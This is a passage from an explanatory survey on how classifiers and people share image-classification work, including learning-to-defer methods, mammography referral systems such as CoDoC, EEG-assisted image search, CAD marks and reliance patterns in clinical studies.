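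Models that answer questions about medical images have a similar problem when they state their own confidence. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests whether stated confidence can be used to decide when to defer on brain scans, cites audits in which models' average confidence in their wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97. Deferring only when confidence is below 0.8 would miss many of those errors.

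### Taking the person's errors into account

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score gives only the classifier's expected error. The rule also depends on the person's expected error, which varies from image to image too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide them despite its uncertainty.

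Madras and colleagues named their approach "learning to defer". They proved that when the person's expected loss is the same on every image, the approach reduces to an older method in which the classifier can refuse an image for a fixed penalty. They simulated the decision-makers in their experiments because records of real decisions were hard to obtain.

One way to account for the person's accuracy is to train two models. The first classifies the image, and the second predicts from the image whether the person will be right. The system then sends the image to the person if the person is more likely to be right than the classifier. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, this gives the correct rule for choosing which images to send.

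*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows why training the classifier separately from the rule that routes images to the person can reduce accuracy. Suppose the images fall into two groups, the person is perfect on one of them, and the classifier can separate classes only with a single straight line. Training the classifier alone fits the line to both groups, and it may end up poor at both. It would be better to fit the line only to the second group and send the first to the person. In 200 simulated problems of this kind, training the classifier and the routing rule together gave an accuracy 6.4 percentage points higher on average than training them separately.

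### Training the classifier and the routing rule together

Joint training tries to minimise the expected loss of the whole system:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[(1 - r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y] + r(x)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[m \neq y] + c\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, y is the true class, h(x) is the classifier's answer and m is the person's. The routing rule r(x) is 1 for images that go to the person and 0 for the rest. The symbol 𝟙[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So the formula counts only the person's mistakes on images that go to the person and only the classifier's mistakes on the rest.

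A network can't learn from this formula directly. Training works by many small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so it gives no sign of which direction is better. Mozannar and Sontag solve this by adding "pass" to the network's list of classes. The network divides a total probability of 1 among the ordinary classes and "pass", and training on each image minimises

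$$-\log p_y(x) - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{\text{pass}}(x)$$

The first term rewards probability on the true class. The second rewards probability on "pass", but only for images that the person got right.

With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the output for a class settles at the chance that the class is correct, divided by 1 plus the chance that the person is right. The output for "pass" settles at the chance that the person is right, divided by the same number. For a hard image in the two-class example, the classes get 0.60/1.80 = 0.33 and 0.40/1.80 = 0.22, and "pass" gets 0.80/1.80 = 0.44. "Pass" is the largest, so the image goes to the person. For an easy image, the likelier class gets 0.98/1.92 = 0.51 and "pass" gets 0.92/1.92 = 0.48, so the classifier decides. Choosing the largest output therefore gives the same decisions as the deferral rule when there is no penalty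 for asking the person.

Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of small images that were each labeled by about fifty people. They simulated a typical annotator by sampling from each image's labels.

| | Accuracy of the pair | Share decided by the classifier | Classifier's accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |
| Trained separately | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |

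The annotator alone was right on 95.2%, so the separately trained pair gained nothing over the person. The jointly trained pair did better than the person, but it also used more than twice as many human readings. The comparison is weak evidence about the best networks of the time, because Mozannar and Sontag deliberately used a weakened network in their main experiments on these pictures. They note that a fully tuned version of the same design can reach 96.2% alone.

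Joint training helped more when data were scarce. With 2,000 training pictures and a simulated person who knew five of the ten classes perfectly, it raised the pair's accuracy from about 62% to 70%.

Researchers have since tried to send fewer images to the person. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an estimate of the network's uncertainty to a learned deferral rule. On chest X-rays that might show fluid around the lungs, this cut the share of patients referred to the person from 69% to 36%. The system's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who have the condition, stayed at 0.96.

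Theorists have also looked for better training formulas. The guarantee for the formula with the "pass" class assumes a network that can fit anything. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that this formula and its early successors lack a guarantee for more limited networks. Even if the network could represent a classifier and routing rule that make no errors, training may not find them.

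### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, tested joint training with records of real people's answers. One of their methods uses three networks. The first estimates the true class from the image, the second predicts the person's answer from the image, and the third estimates the true class from the image and the person's answer together. The system uses these estimates to calculate how much the person's answer would improve its decision on average. It queries the person only if that improvement exceeds the cost of the query, so it won't query even a very accurate person when no answer could change its decision.

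The first task was to sort galaxies into five classes, with 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing. The person's answer was one volunteer's label, and the reference standard was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers. The second task was to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using 127 microscope slides. Pathologists judged the slides under realistic time pressure, and another pathologist with no time limit provided the reference standard.

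Wilder and colleagues compared joint training with a version in which they trained each network separately. They measured loss as errors plus the cost of asking, and varied the cost of one question from zero to a fifth of an error. The average reductions in loss from joint training were:

| Network | Galaxies | Lymph nodes | Lymph nodes, missed cancers counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 38.9% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
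| Two layers, 20 units | not reported | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 0.03% | 1.7% |

The gain from joint training shrinks as the network gets larger, because a network that can handle every kind of image benefits less from specialising. These networks were all tiny and worked from a list of measurements, such as the size of the largest suspicious region, so joint training would probably add less to a large modern network with plenty of data.

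In the lymph-node task, the jointly trained system specialised in slides that the pathologists often got wrong. Two measurements were enough to identify a group containing just 10% of the slides but more than 68% of the pathologists' errors. The separately trained system was wrong on 29% of this group and the jointly trained one on none, but the jointly trained system made more errors on slides where the pathologists were almost perfect. Joint training reduced the overall loss by only 2%. The group also contained only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the perfect score rests on very few cases.

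On one class of galaxies, joint training made the network worse alone but better with the volunteers. Hemmer and colleagues found the same tradeoff with their complementary network. A classifier trained this way depends on the people it was trained to work with, so a hospital that replaced its pathologists with people who make different mistakes might need to retrain the system.

### Decision referral in mammography

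Hospitals often can't retrain a commercial program, because of regulation or because the maker keeps it closed, but they can still decide how to use its scores. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated one way of doing this, which they call decision referral, using their own program and records from the German screening programme.

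The system calls a mammogram normal if the program's score is below a lower threshold, and suspicious if the score is above an upper threshold. Mammograms with scores in between go to a radiologist, who isn't shown the program's result. In the main setting, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of normal mammograms scored below the upper one.

The team chose the thresholds on one set of images and tested them on others, including 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal mammograms from two screening sites that had supplied no training data:

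| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal mammograms cleared by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Program alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, set for fewer false alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

In the main setting, the pair beat both the radiologist and the program on both measures, although the program was worse than the radiologist overall. This was possible because the program outperformed the radiologists on the mammograms with extreme scores. The program's AUC was 0.982 on those mammograms and 0.951 on the whole set, but leaving out the middling scores would raise almost any classifier's AUC, so the program has to be compared with radiologists on the same mammograms.

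The test included only cancers found in the original screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. It therefore can't show how often the program would have caught a cancer that both radiologists missed, or how often it would have cleared the mammogram automatically. The comparison is also with a single radiologist, whereas German screening uses two. Vara, a company that employed several of the authors, funded the study.

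The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every automatic decision and read the referred mammograms as accurately as before. People may behave differently when they know that a machine has referred a case to them. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did without a model.

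### Learning where the clinician does better

Decision referral assumes that the images to pass to the person are those with scores in the middle of the range. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, learns from past cases which scores to pass on. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) designed it to work with any finished program, as they describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. For each past case, CoDoC needs the program's score, the clinician's answer and the true diagnosis.

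The program calls an image normal if it scores below the operating point, so a clinician can change the result only by flagging the image. Suppose the operating point is 50 and the past cases include 200 cancers and 10,000 normal images. Among images that scored around 40, clinicians flagged 4 cancers and 60 normal images. Passing images in this range to clinicians would therefore raise sensitivity by 2 percentage points and lower specificity by 0.6. If the hospital gives the two measures equal weight, it should pass these images on. Among images that scored around 10, clinicians flagged 1 cancer and 200 normal images. Passing these on would raise sensitivity by only 0.5 points and lower specificity by 2, so with the same weighting the hospital should keep the program's result. Above the operating point, the hospital should weigh the healthy people whom clinicians correctly clear against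 the cancers they wrongly clear.

Cancers are rare, so the count at any one score depends heavily on luck. For British mammograms, the team fitted CoDoC to 12,169 past cases, only 243 of which were cancers. Many pairs of thresholds would fit such data equally well, and some would do badly on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths the counts across neighbouring scores before comparing them, and uses further cases to choose how much to smooth.

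The team then tested CoDoC on records from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. In one version, a single reader judged the images that the program didn't decide. In another, those images went through Britain's usual double reading, with a third opinion where needed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
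| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Double reading alone | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last row is the most convincing. CoDoC with double reading did better on both measures than either double reading or the program alone, and the team reports that it cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

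Some of the other gains are smaller than they look. With the first reader, sensitivity under the setting for sensitivity was 7.7 percentage points higher than the program's, but there were also more false alarms. By the bell-curve estimate, the program alone could have reached a sensitivity of about 70% at the same specificity if its operating point had been lowered, so deferral added only about 2 points.

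Dvijotham and colleagues also say that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading, while using 15% of one reader's workload. Its specificity was slightly higher than double reading's, but its sensitivity was 64.4% rather than 67.6%, so it found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. The team's tests allowed a margin of 5 percentage points when judging whether one result was no worse than another, which a screening programme might not accept.

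On a set of American mammograms with a different classifier, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. The classifier alone was much weaker than the radiologists, with a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 70.0%, so a poor classifier can still help if the system uses it on the right images. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

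The team also tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of them. With the other two, no rule based on the program's score could have significantly improved the results. CoDoC treats all images with the same score alike, so it can't help when the images that clinicians judge better are scattered across the whole range of scores.

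### Newer systems

Researchers have since applied the idea to other scans. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system that grades liver scarring, using a decision model to choose between a network and a radiologist. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the network was better at early scarring. The system reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%. *DeferredSeg* (2026) describes a program that outlines an organ or a tumour and passes only the difficult pixels to a person.

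Many screening studies route by risk instead, sending the highest-scoring scans to more readers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past examinations in which this could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Routing by risk differs from the deferral rule because a scan with an obvious tumour has a very high risk score, even though a person may be no more likely than the program to judge it correctly.

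### Who should do the delegating?

So far the classifier has chosen which images to hand over. A person could choose instead, keeping some images and giving the rest to the classifier. In *Collaboration and delegation between humans and AI*, Fügener and colleagues compared the two arrangements in three experiments on image classification. The classifier was more accurate than the people. People improved when they could delegate to it, but they still did no better than the classifier alone. The best results came when the classifier gave people the images on which it had low confidence.

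In theory, people could have outperformed every other arrangement by delegating well, but they didn't, partly because they had no clear strategy and partly because they misjudged their own ability. They often misjudged how difficult the hard images were, so they kept some that they then got wrong. Trying harder didn't solve this. A classifier's confidence scores can also be inaccurate, as the language model's were on deception, but a clinic can check them against thousands of known outcomes and adjust the threshold.

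Knowing exactly which images they find hard wouldn't be enough either, because the person also needs to know how the classifier does on the same images. In the example of 1,000 images, a person who knew only which ones they found hard might keep the 800 easy images and hand over the 200 hard ones. The pair would then get 736 + 120 = 856 right, or 85.6%, which is worse than either alone. To reach 94.4%, the person has to hand over the easy images and keep the hard ones, because the classifier is even less accurate than they are on the hard ones.

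## How can the work on one image be shared?

Deferral gives each image to either the person or the program. The two can also work on the same image, each doing part of the job. The person might glance at pieces of the image while the program searches, judge spots that the program has marked, point at something for the program to outline, or answer questions from the program. Partway through, one passes the other something such as a ranking, a mark or a click, and a mistake at that point can spoil the rest of the work.

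### Glancing at satellite images

An analyst looking for missile sites in a satellite photograph may have to search hundreds of millions of pixels. *In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor* (Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues, 2010) describes systems that cut the photograph into small tiles and show the analyst five to ten per second, while electrodes on the scalp record brain activity. The paper calls this "cortically coupled computer vision".

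When a rare target appears in such a stream, the brain's electrical activity changes in a typical way within the next second. The program can't tell from this what the analyst saw, only how likely it is that the tile caught the analyst's attention. With 64 electrodes and about 100 measurements from each, every tile produces 6,400 numbers, and the program has few examples of targets to learn from. It therefore divides the second into ten windows and calculates an interest score for the tile:

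$$y = \sum_k v_k \sum_i w_{ki}\, x_{ki}$$

Here $x_{ki}$ is the voltage at electrode i in window k, $w_{ki}$ is the weight of that electrode in that window, and $v_k$ is the weight of the window. The program has to learn 650 weights instead of 6,400. *Cortically coupled computer vision for rapid image search* (Gerson, Parra and Sajda, 2006) reports an earlier test in which sorting 2,500 images by a score of this kind moved 92% of the targets into the first 250, averaged over five people.

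Sajda and colleagues argue against having the analyst press a button because reaction times vary too much to match a press to one tile at these speeds, responding is slower and more tiring, and people who have to respond may overanalyse what they see. Brain signals can also reveal targets that people fail to report. In another experiment, volunteers watched bursts of 49 satellite clips, with each burst lasting about four seconds, and then said whether any clip had shown an aeroplane. When they wrongly said no, their brain signals still separated the aeroplane clips from the others with a median AUC of 0.83.

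For the missile search, five people worked on one greyscale photograph of about 450 million pixels. The program first picked the 40 most likely places. The team mixed these with 760 filler tiles, because people lose focus when targets are too common or too rare, and showed them at five per second. *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar format, in which about 4% of the images contained a target. In the missile search, the brain signal removed about half of the program's false alarms when the cutoff was low enough to keep every real missile site. The analysts then went through the ranked places in their usual software and found sites about four times as fast as they did unaided.

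The fourfold gain is the whole system's improvement over an unaided search, so much of it may come from the program's list of 40 places. An analyst who looked at each place for four seconds would finish in 160 seconds, the time it takes to show 800 tiles at five per second. That analyst would need no electrodes and no training session, which typically takes another 8 to 12 minutes at this speed. Glancing makes more sense when the program lists thousands of places.

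The person can also go first, which is useful when nobody can tell the program in advance what to look for. In a test with helipads, people saw tiles at ten per second. The program used the tiles with high interest scores as examples and searched for similar ones. Of the 20 tiles ranked highest by brain signals alone, 9 contained no helipad. After the program's search, only 3 of the top 20 had none.

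This arrangement fails when a tile catches the eye for some other reason, because the program then searches for more of the wrong thing. Sajda and colleagues had the program discard examples that didn't fit the rest, and without this step the program barely improved on the brain signal. They also centred the tiles on the helipads. Brain signals are much weaker for targets away from the centre of the tile, and in a real search nobody would know where to centre the tiles unless a program had looked first.

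### Buttons and hidden objects

People can label images quickly by pressing a key if several of them view the same images. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, showed online workers ten images per second and asked them to press a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog. The presses came 378 milliseconds after the image on average, with a standard deviation of 92, so a press could refer to any of about four images. Each worker saw the images in a different order, so a dog had different neighbours each time and only the dog consistently drew presses across workers. The program combined the presses with an image classifier's estimate of how likely each image was to show a dog.

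Five workers together spent half a second on each image, while three workers going at their own pace spent 5.1 seconds. In both cases, 97% of their positive labels were correct. Sensitivity was 81% with the faster method, down from 96% with the slower one. That matters little to someone collecting pictures of dogs, who can find more, but it would matter a great deal in a search for missiles or tumours. With ten workers, the faster method's sensitivity returned to 96%, and the work was still about five times faster than with three workers going at their own pace.

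When workers had to press for images that did not contain a dog, the method caught only 31% of them. Krishna and colleagues suggest that people can notice a dog almost at once but have to search the whole image to be sure there isn't one.

A more recent test used a much better classifier. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection*, trained a neural network to say whether a picture contained a camouflaged object. To measure its uncertainty, they gave the network one slightly altered copy of each picture and five heavily altered ones, and measured how much its answers differed. They then deferred the most uncertain pictures to eight people, who glanced at them at a rate of one per second, and replaced the network's answers with readings of the people's brain signals.

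The network alone had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 89.9%, and the brain signals alone 76.8%. The results for the pair were:

| Share of pictures passed to the person | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92.1% |
| 20% | 92.8% |
| 30% | 92.3% |
| 40% | 90.4% |

People could help, despite being less accurate than the network, because the network was right only slightly more than half the time on the fifth of the pictures it was least certain about. Giving people that 20% produced about seven more correct answers on a test set of 250 pictures, and the team chose 20% as the best share from these same results. When people received 40% of the pictures, three of the eight person-network pairs were less accurate than the network alone.

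People mostly helped by correcting false alarms. Yang and colleagues noticed that when the network reported an object in an empty background, a person could easily see that nothing was there. Objects the network missed were usually hard for people to see too.

### Letting a glance set the detector's threshold

The Sydney team that combined radiologists' glances with a mammogram detector also suggested using the gist signal to set the detector's operating point. A radiologist would see the mammogram for half a second and rate it, then turn on the detector's marks. The detector would mark more if the radiologist had found the image suspicious and less if it had looked normal. The team hoped this would reduce false marks, which can distract and tire radiologists.

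If the glance and the detector make unrelated errors and their evidence follows bell curves, we can calculate how far the operating point should move. Each standard deviation of extra suspicion in the glance should lower it by $d_{\text{glance}}/d_{\text{detector}}$ standard deviations of the detector's score. For the averaged glance and the detector in the Sydney experiment, this is 1.00/1.14, or about 0.88. Suppose the detector flags 10% of normal mammograms after a neutral glance:

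| Glance rating | Cancers flagged | Normal mammograms flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more suspicious | 77% | 34% |
| Neutral | 44% | 10% |
| One standard deviation less suspicious | 15% | 1.5% |

Moving the operating point this way has the same effect as adding a weighted glance rating to the detector's score. The evidence for the proposal is therefore the Sydney experiment, which only combined scores and did not test the procedure in a reading room.

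The main danger, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that the detector would leave most cancers unmarked after a reassuring glance, even though Gandomkar and colleagues found that a single radiologist's low rating does little to rule cancer out. A safer rule would lower the operating point after a suspicious glance and leave it unchanged after a reassuring one. But this rule could only add marks, so the clinic would have to start from a stricter setting to get fewer false ones. It would also have to fit the rule to each radiologist, since some radiologists' glances made the detector worse.

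### Marks on a mammogram

In a much older arrangement, the program picks out details and the person makes the judgement. The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and NEJM Clinician reports that American clinics came to use it for almost three quarters of screening mammograms. These programs looked for visual features that engineers had specified by hand. The radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram first, then display the program's marks and look again at those places. Used this way, the marks could add recalls but not cancel any, so the pair would gain accuracy only if the radiologist was good at telling true marks from false ones.

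Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs can make many false marks. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested one on 120 earlier mammograms that radiologists had read as negative, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found before their next screening. The program made an average of 2.8 marks per case. It marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 cancer cases, but also marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. At that rate, ordinary screening would produce about 2,800 marks per 1,000 women. About 5 of those women would have cancer, so even if the program marked every cancer in two views, only about 1 mark in 280 would be correct.

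Nineteen radiologists read these cases with and without the marks. Seventeen of them found more cancers with the marks, but all nineteen recalled more women. Their d′ hardly changed, so the marks seem to have made them more willing to recall women without making them better at telling who had cancer. They also dismissed some correct marks, since the program marked the cancer in 52% of the cancer cases but the radiologists recalled only 42%.

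Clinics had similar results. A 2007 study covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which started using computer-aided detection during the study. At those seven, recalls rose from 10.1% to 13.2% of mammograms and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while cancers found per 1,000 mammograms went from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity appeared to rise, but only 156 of the mammograms read with the program came from women with cancer, too few to rule out chance. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found slightly more recalls and no change in sensitivity.

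The mammograms in the 2007 report came from 1998 to 2002, so the radiologists may still have been getting used to the programs. Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, made the comparison again after clinics had moved to digital images. According to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), the study covered more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, and no measure of accuracy improved. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites its sensitivity and specificity. From these and the earlier figures, we can calculate d′ for all three comparisons:

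| | Sensitivity without marks | Sensitivity with marks | Specificity without marks | Specificity with marks | d′ without marks | d′ with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 radiologists, earlier mammograms | 32.2% | 42.1% | 83.1% | 76.1% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Seven facilities, before and after | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% | 2.15 | 2.13 |
| Lehman and colleagues | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% | 2.51 | 2.43 |

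The marks did change which cancers radiologists found. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* notes that clinics with the program detected more ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts, but no additional invasive cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ often appears as tiny specks of calcium, which stand out sharply and are easy for a simple program to find.

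Kyono, Gilbert and van der Schaar (2018), in *MAMMO*, attribute the failure to a mismatch between radiologists and the software, since many radiologists either relied on the marks alone or ignored them. They also cite a finding that the programs added 20% to reading time. Detectors that search region by region also tend to miss signs that depend on context, such as a difference between the left and right breasts or a small change since the last scan. The radiologist was supposed to supply that context, but a mark draws the radiologist's attention to one spot.

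Newer detectors learn their features from examples and raise far fewer false alarms. The program in the Danish screening study flagged 2.5% of women without cancer while finding about as many cancers as the first radiologist. The older program had marked 82% of the cases without cancer. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the older program's marks only prompted a second look, but the gap is very large. Newer programs also give a score for the whole examination, so a clinic can show radiologists only the strongest findings, or use the score to decide who reads the mammogram. Some also use more context, such as the program by Kyono and colleagues, which combines all four standard views of the two breasts and can therefore compare left with right.

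### The person points and the program draws

Doctors often need the exact outline of a tumour, for instance to measure its growth or to aim radiation at it. Drawing the outline by hand is slow, especially on a scan with hundreds of slices. In interactive segmentation, the person clicks on the object or draws a box around it, and the program returns an outline. If the outline is wrong, the person clicks on a part that the program missed or wrongly included, and the program returns a new outline.

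Meta's Segment Anything, released in 2023, is the best-known program of this kind. It does most of its computing once per image, so it can answer each click almost immediately. Someone who clicks on a shirt might want the shirt or the whole person, so the program offers up to three outlines and estimates how good each one is. Meta's annotators used early versions to collect training data, and their time per object fell from 34 seconds to 14 as the program improved. With the 2024 version, which follows objects through video, annotation time per frame fell from 37.8 seconds to 4.5.

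The usual measure of accuracy is the Dice score, which compares the program's outline A with a reference outline B:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The bars stand for area, and A ∩ B is the area inside both outlines. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 88, the score is 0.88. MedSAM, a version of Segment Anything retrained on medical images, reached a median score of about 0.88 on tumours of the upper throat in scans from outside its training data. In a separate test on tumours of the adrenal gland, it cut two experts' time by about 82%.

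MedSAM has trouble with branching structures such as blood vessels, because a box around an artery often also contains a vein. Faint edges cause problems for any such program, and the person then has to correct the outline by hand. Suppose drawing an outline takes 60 seconds, while placing a box and checking the result takes 10. Even if the person has to redraw a third of the program's outlines from scratch, the average is 30 seconds, half the original time. The saving disappears when five outlines in six need redrawing.

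These results show that the pair is faster than the person, but they can't easily show that it is more accurate. The reference outline usually comes from a person too, so a program that traced the edge better than that expert would score lower for it. To test for complementarity, researchers would need a better reference, such as a tissue sample that shows where the tumour ended.

### The program asks questions

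Most people who photograph an unfamiliar bird can't name it, but they can say whether it has a crest. In 2010 Steve Branson and colleagues built a system that uses such answers to identify 200 species. The program first estimates the probability of each species from the photograph. It then asks a question about something visible, updates the probabilities and chooses the next question. After t answers, the probability of species c is

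$$P(c \mid x, u_1, \dots, u_t) \propto P(c \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(u_i \mid c)$$

Here x is the photograph and $u_i$ is the person's answer to question i. The system estimates the chance of each answer for each species from earlier users' answers, so it allows for common mistakes. Kerrigan and colleagues used the same rule to combine a person's label with a classifier's probabilities, but here the person describes the bird instead of naming it.

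Suppose the program gives the bird in a photograph a 45% chance of being a cardinal, 40% a summer tanager and 15% a house finch. It then displays the question "Does the bird have a crest?" People answer yes for 90% of cardinals and for 10% of each of the other two species. A yes raises the chance of a cardinal to 88%. A no lowers it to 8% and makes the summer tanager most likely, at 67%.

To choose a question, the program calculates how much, on average, each one would reduce uncertainty about the species. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits when one species is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. In this example, the entropy is 1.46 bits before the question about the crest and 0.93 bits on average afterwards. Asking whether the bird is red would reduce the entropy much less, because all three species can be red.

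On its own, the program was right on fewer than one photograph in five. When the system started from the program's estimates, people had to answer an average of 6.4 yes-or-no questions before it found the right species, compared with 11.1 when it used only their answers. This way of counting assumes that people always recognised the right species when the system showed them pictures of it, which would be difficult with sparrows that differ only in a faint stripe.

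Wrong answers are the main cause of failure. People disagree about whether a beak is "cone-shaped". A bird in shadow can look black to both the person and the program, and the formula then counts the same mistake twice. Current networks can name most of these birds from the photograph alone, so such questions add less. Questions about things outside the photograph, such as the bird's song or where the person saw it, would still give the program information it can't get from the pixels.

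## What changes when the person sees the machine's answer?

In the bird system, the program made the final decision, using the person's answers. In hospitals, the program usually gives its answer as advice, and a clinician decides.

A rule that combines two finished judgements treats every image the same way, but a person who sees the program's answer can check it against the image. In an experiment on blood vessels, one participant replayed the video whenever the program reported a blockage, and often found one they had missed. However, the person's judgement is then no longer separate evidence. A radiologist who has just seen "no cancer" may search the scan less carefully, and is then more likely to miss a tumour that the program missed. Advice can therefore make their errors more correlated.

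To measure the effect of the classifier's advice, researchers need to know what the person would have said without it. Some ask for an answer before showing the advice. Others have the same people judge the same images twice, weeks apart, once with the advice and once without.

### Eight possible outcomes

When a person answers, sees the program's answer and then gives a final answer, each of the three can be right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns. Campagner and colleagues call them reliance patterns. These are the full counts for the knee and colorectal studies described earlier, two of the seven clinical studies they compiled. The colorectal data come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022).

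| Pattern | Clinician's first answer | Program's answer | Final answer | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
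| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |

The final answer is right in patterns 111, 101, 011 and 001. The program is right in 111, 110, 011 and 010. Patterns 111 and 011 appear in both lists, so they cancel when we compare the pair with the program. Writing N for the number of cases in each pattern, the pair beats the program when

$$N_{101} + N_{001} > N_{010} + N_{110}$$

The same cancellation for the person, who is right in 111, 110, 101 and 100, shows that the pair beats the person when

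$$N_{011} + N_{001} > N_{100} + N_{110}$$

Complementarity requires both. If the pair never rejects an answer that the person and the program share, patterns 110 and 001 are empty and the conditions become

$$N_{101} > N_{010} \quad\text{and}\quad N_{011} > N_{100}$$

With two classes, the person and the program disagree in four patterns. The final answer sides with the person in 101, rightly, and in 010, wrongly. It sides with the program in 011, rightly, and in 100, wrongly. So in these disagreements, the final answer must be right more often than wrong both when it sides with the person and when it sides with the program.

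In the knee study, the radiologists improved on their own first answers after seeing the program's, but they still did not beat the program. They corrected 47 of their first answers and changed 32 from right to wrong. Their final answers were right 203 times when the program was wrong, and wrong 249 times when the program was right. When they stood by their own answer against the program, they were right only 46% of the time (202 of 440).

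The endoscopists met both conditions easily, with 1,199 against 424 for the program and 1,072 against 713 for the person. When they kept their own answer despite the program disagreeing, they were right 79% of the time.

### Why four of the seven studies failed

Clinicians did better with the program's advice than without it in all seven studies, but with advice they beat the program in only three. The last two columns below, calculated from the published counts, show how often clinicians kept their own answer when it differed from the program's.

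| | Clinician | Program | Final answer | Kept own answer when it was right | Kept own answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
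| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |

The program was more accurate than the clinicians in each of the four failures and less accurate in each of the three successes. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong program can prevent complementarity if the clinicians can't tell when it is wrong. They suggest that people rely too heavily on such a program and stop correcting it.

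Their counts fit better with clinicians overruling the program too often than with clinicians deferring to it too much. In the four failures, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and most of the accuracy they lost came from overruling the program when it was right. If they had accepted its answer every time, they would at least have matched its accuracy.

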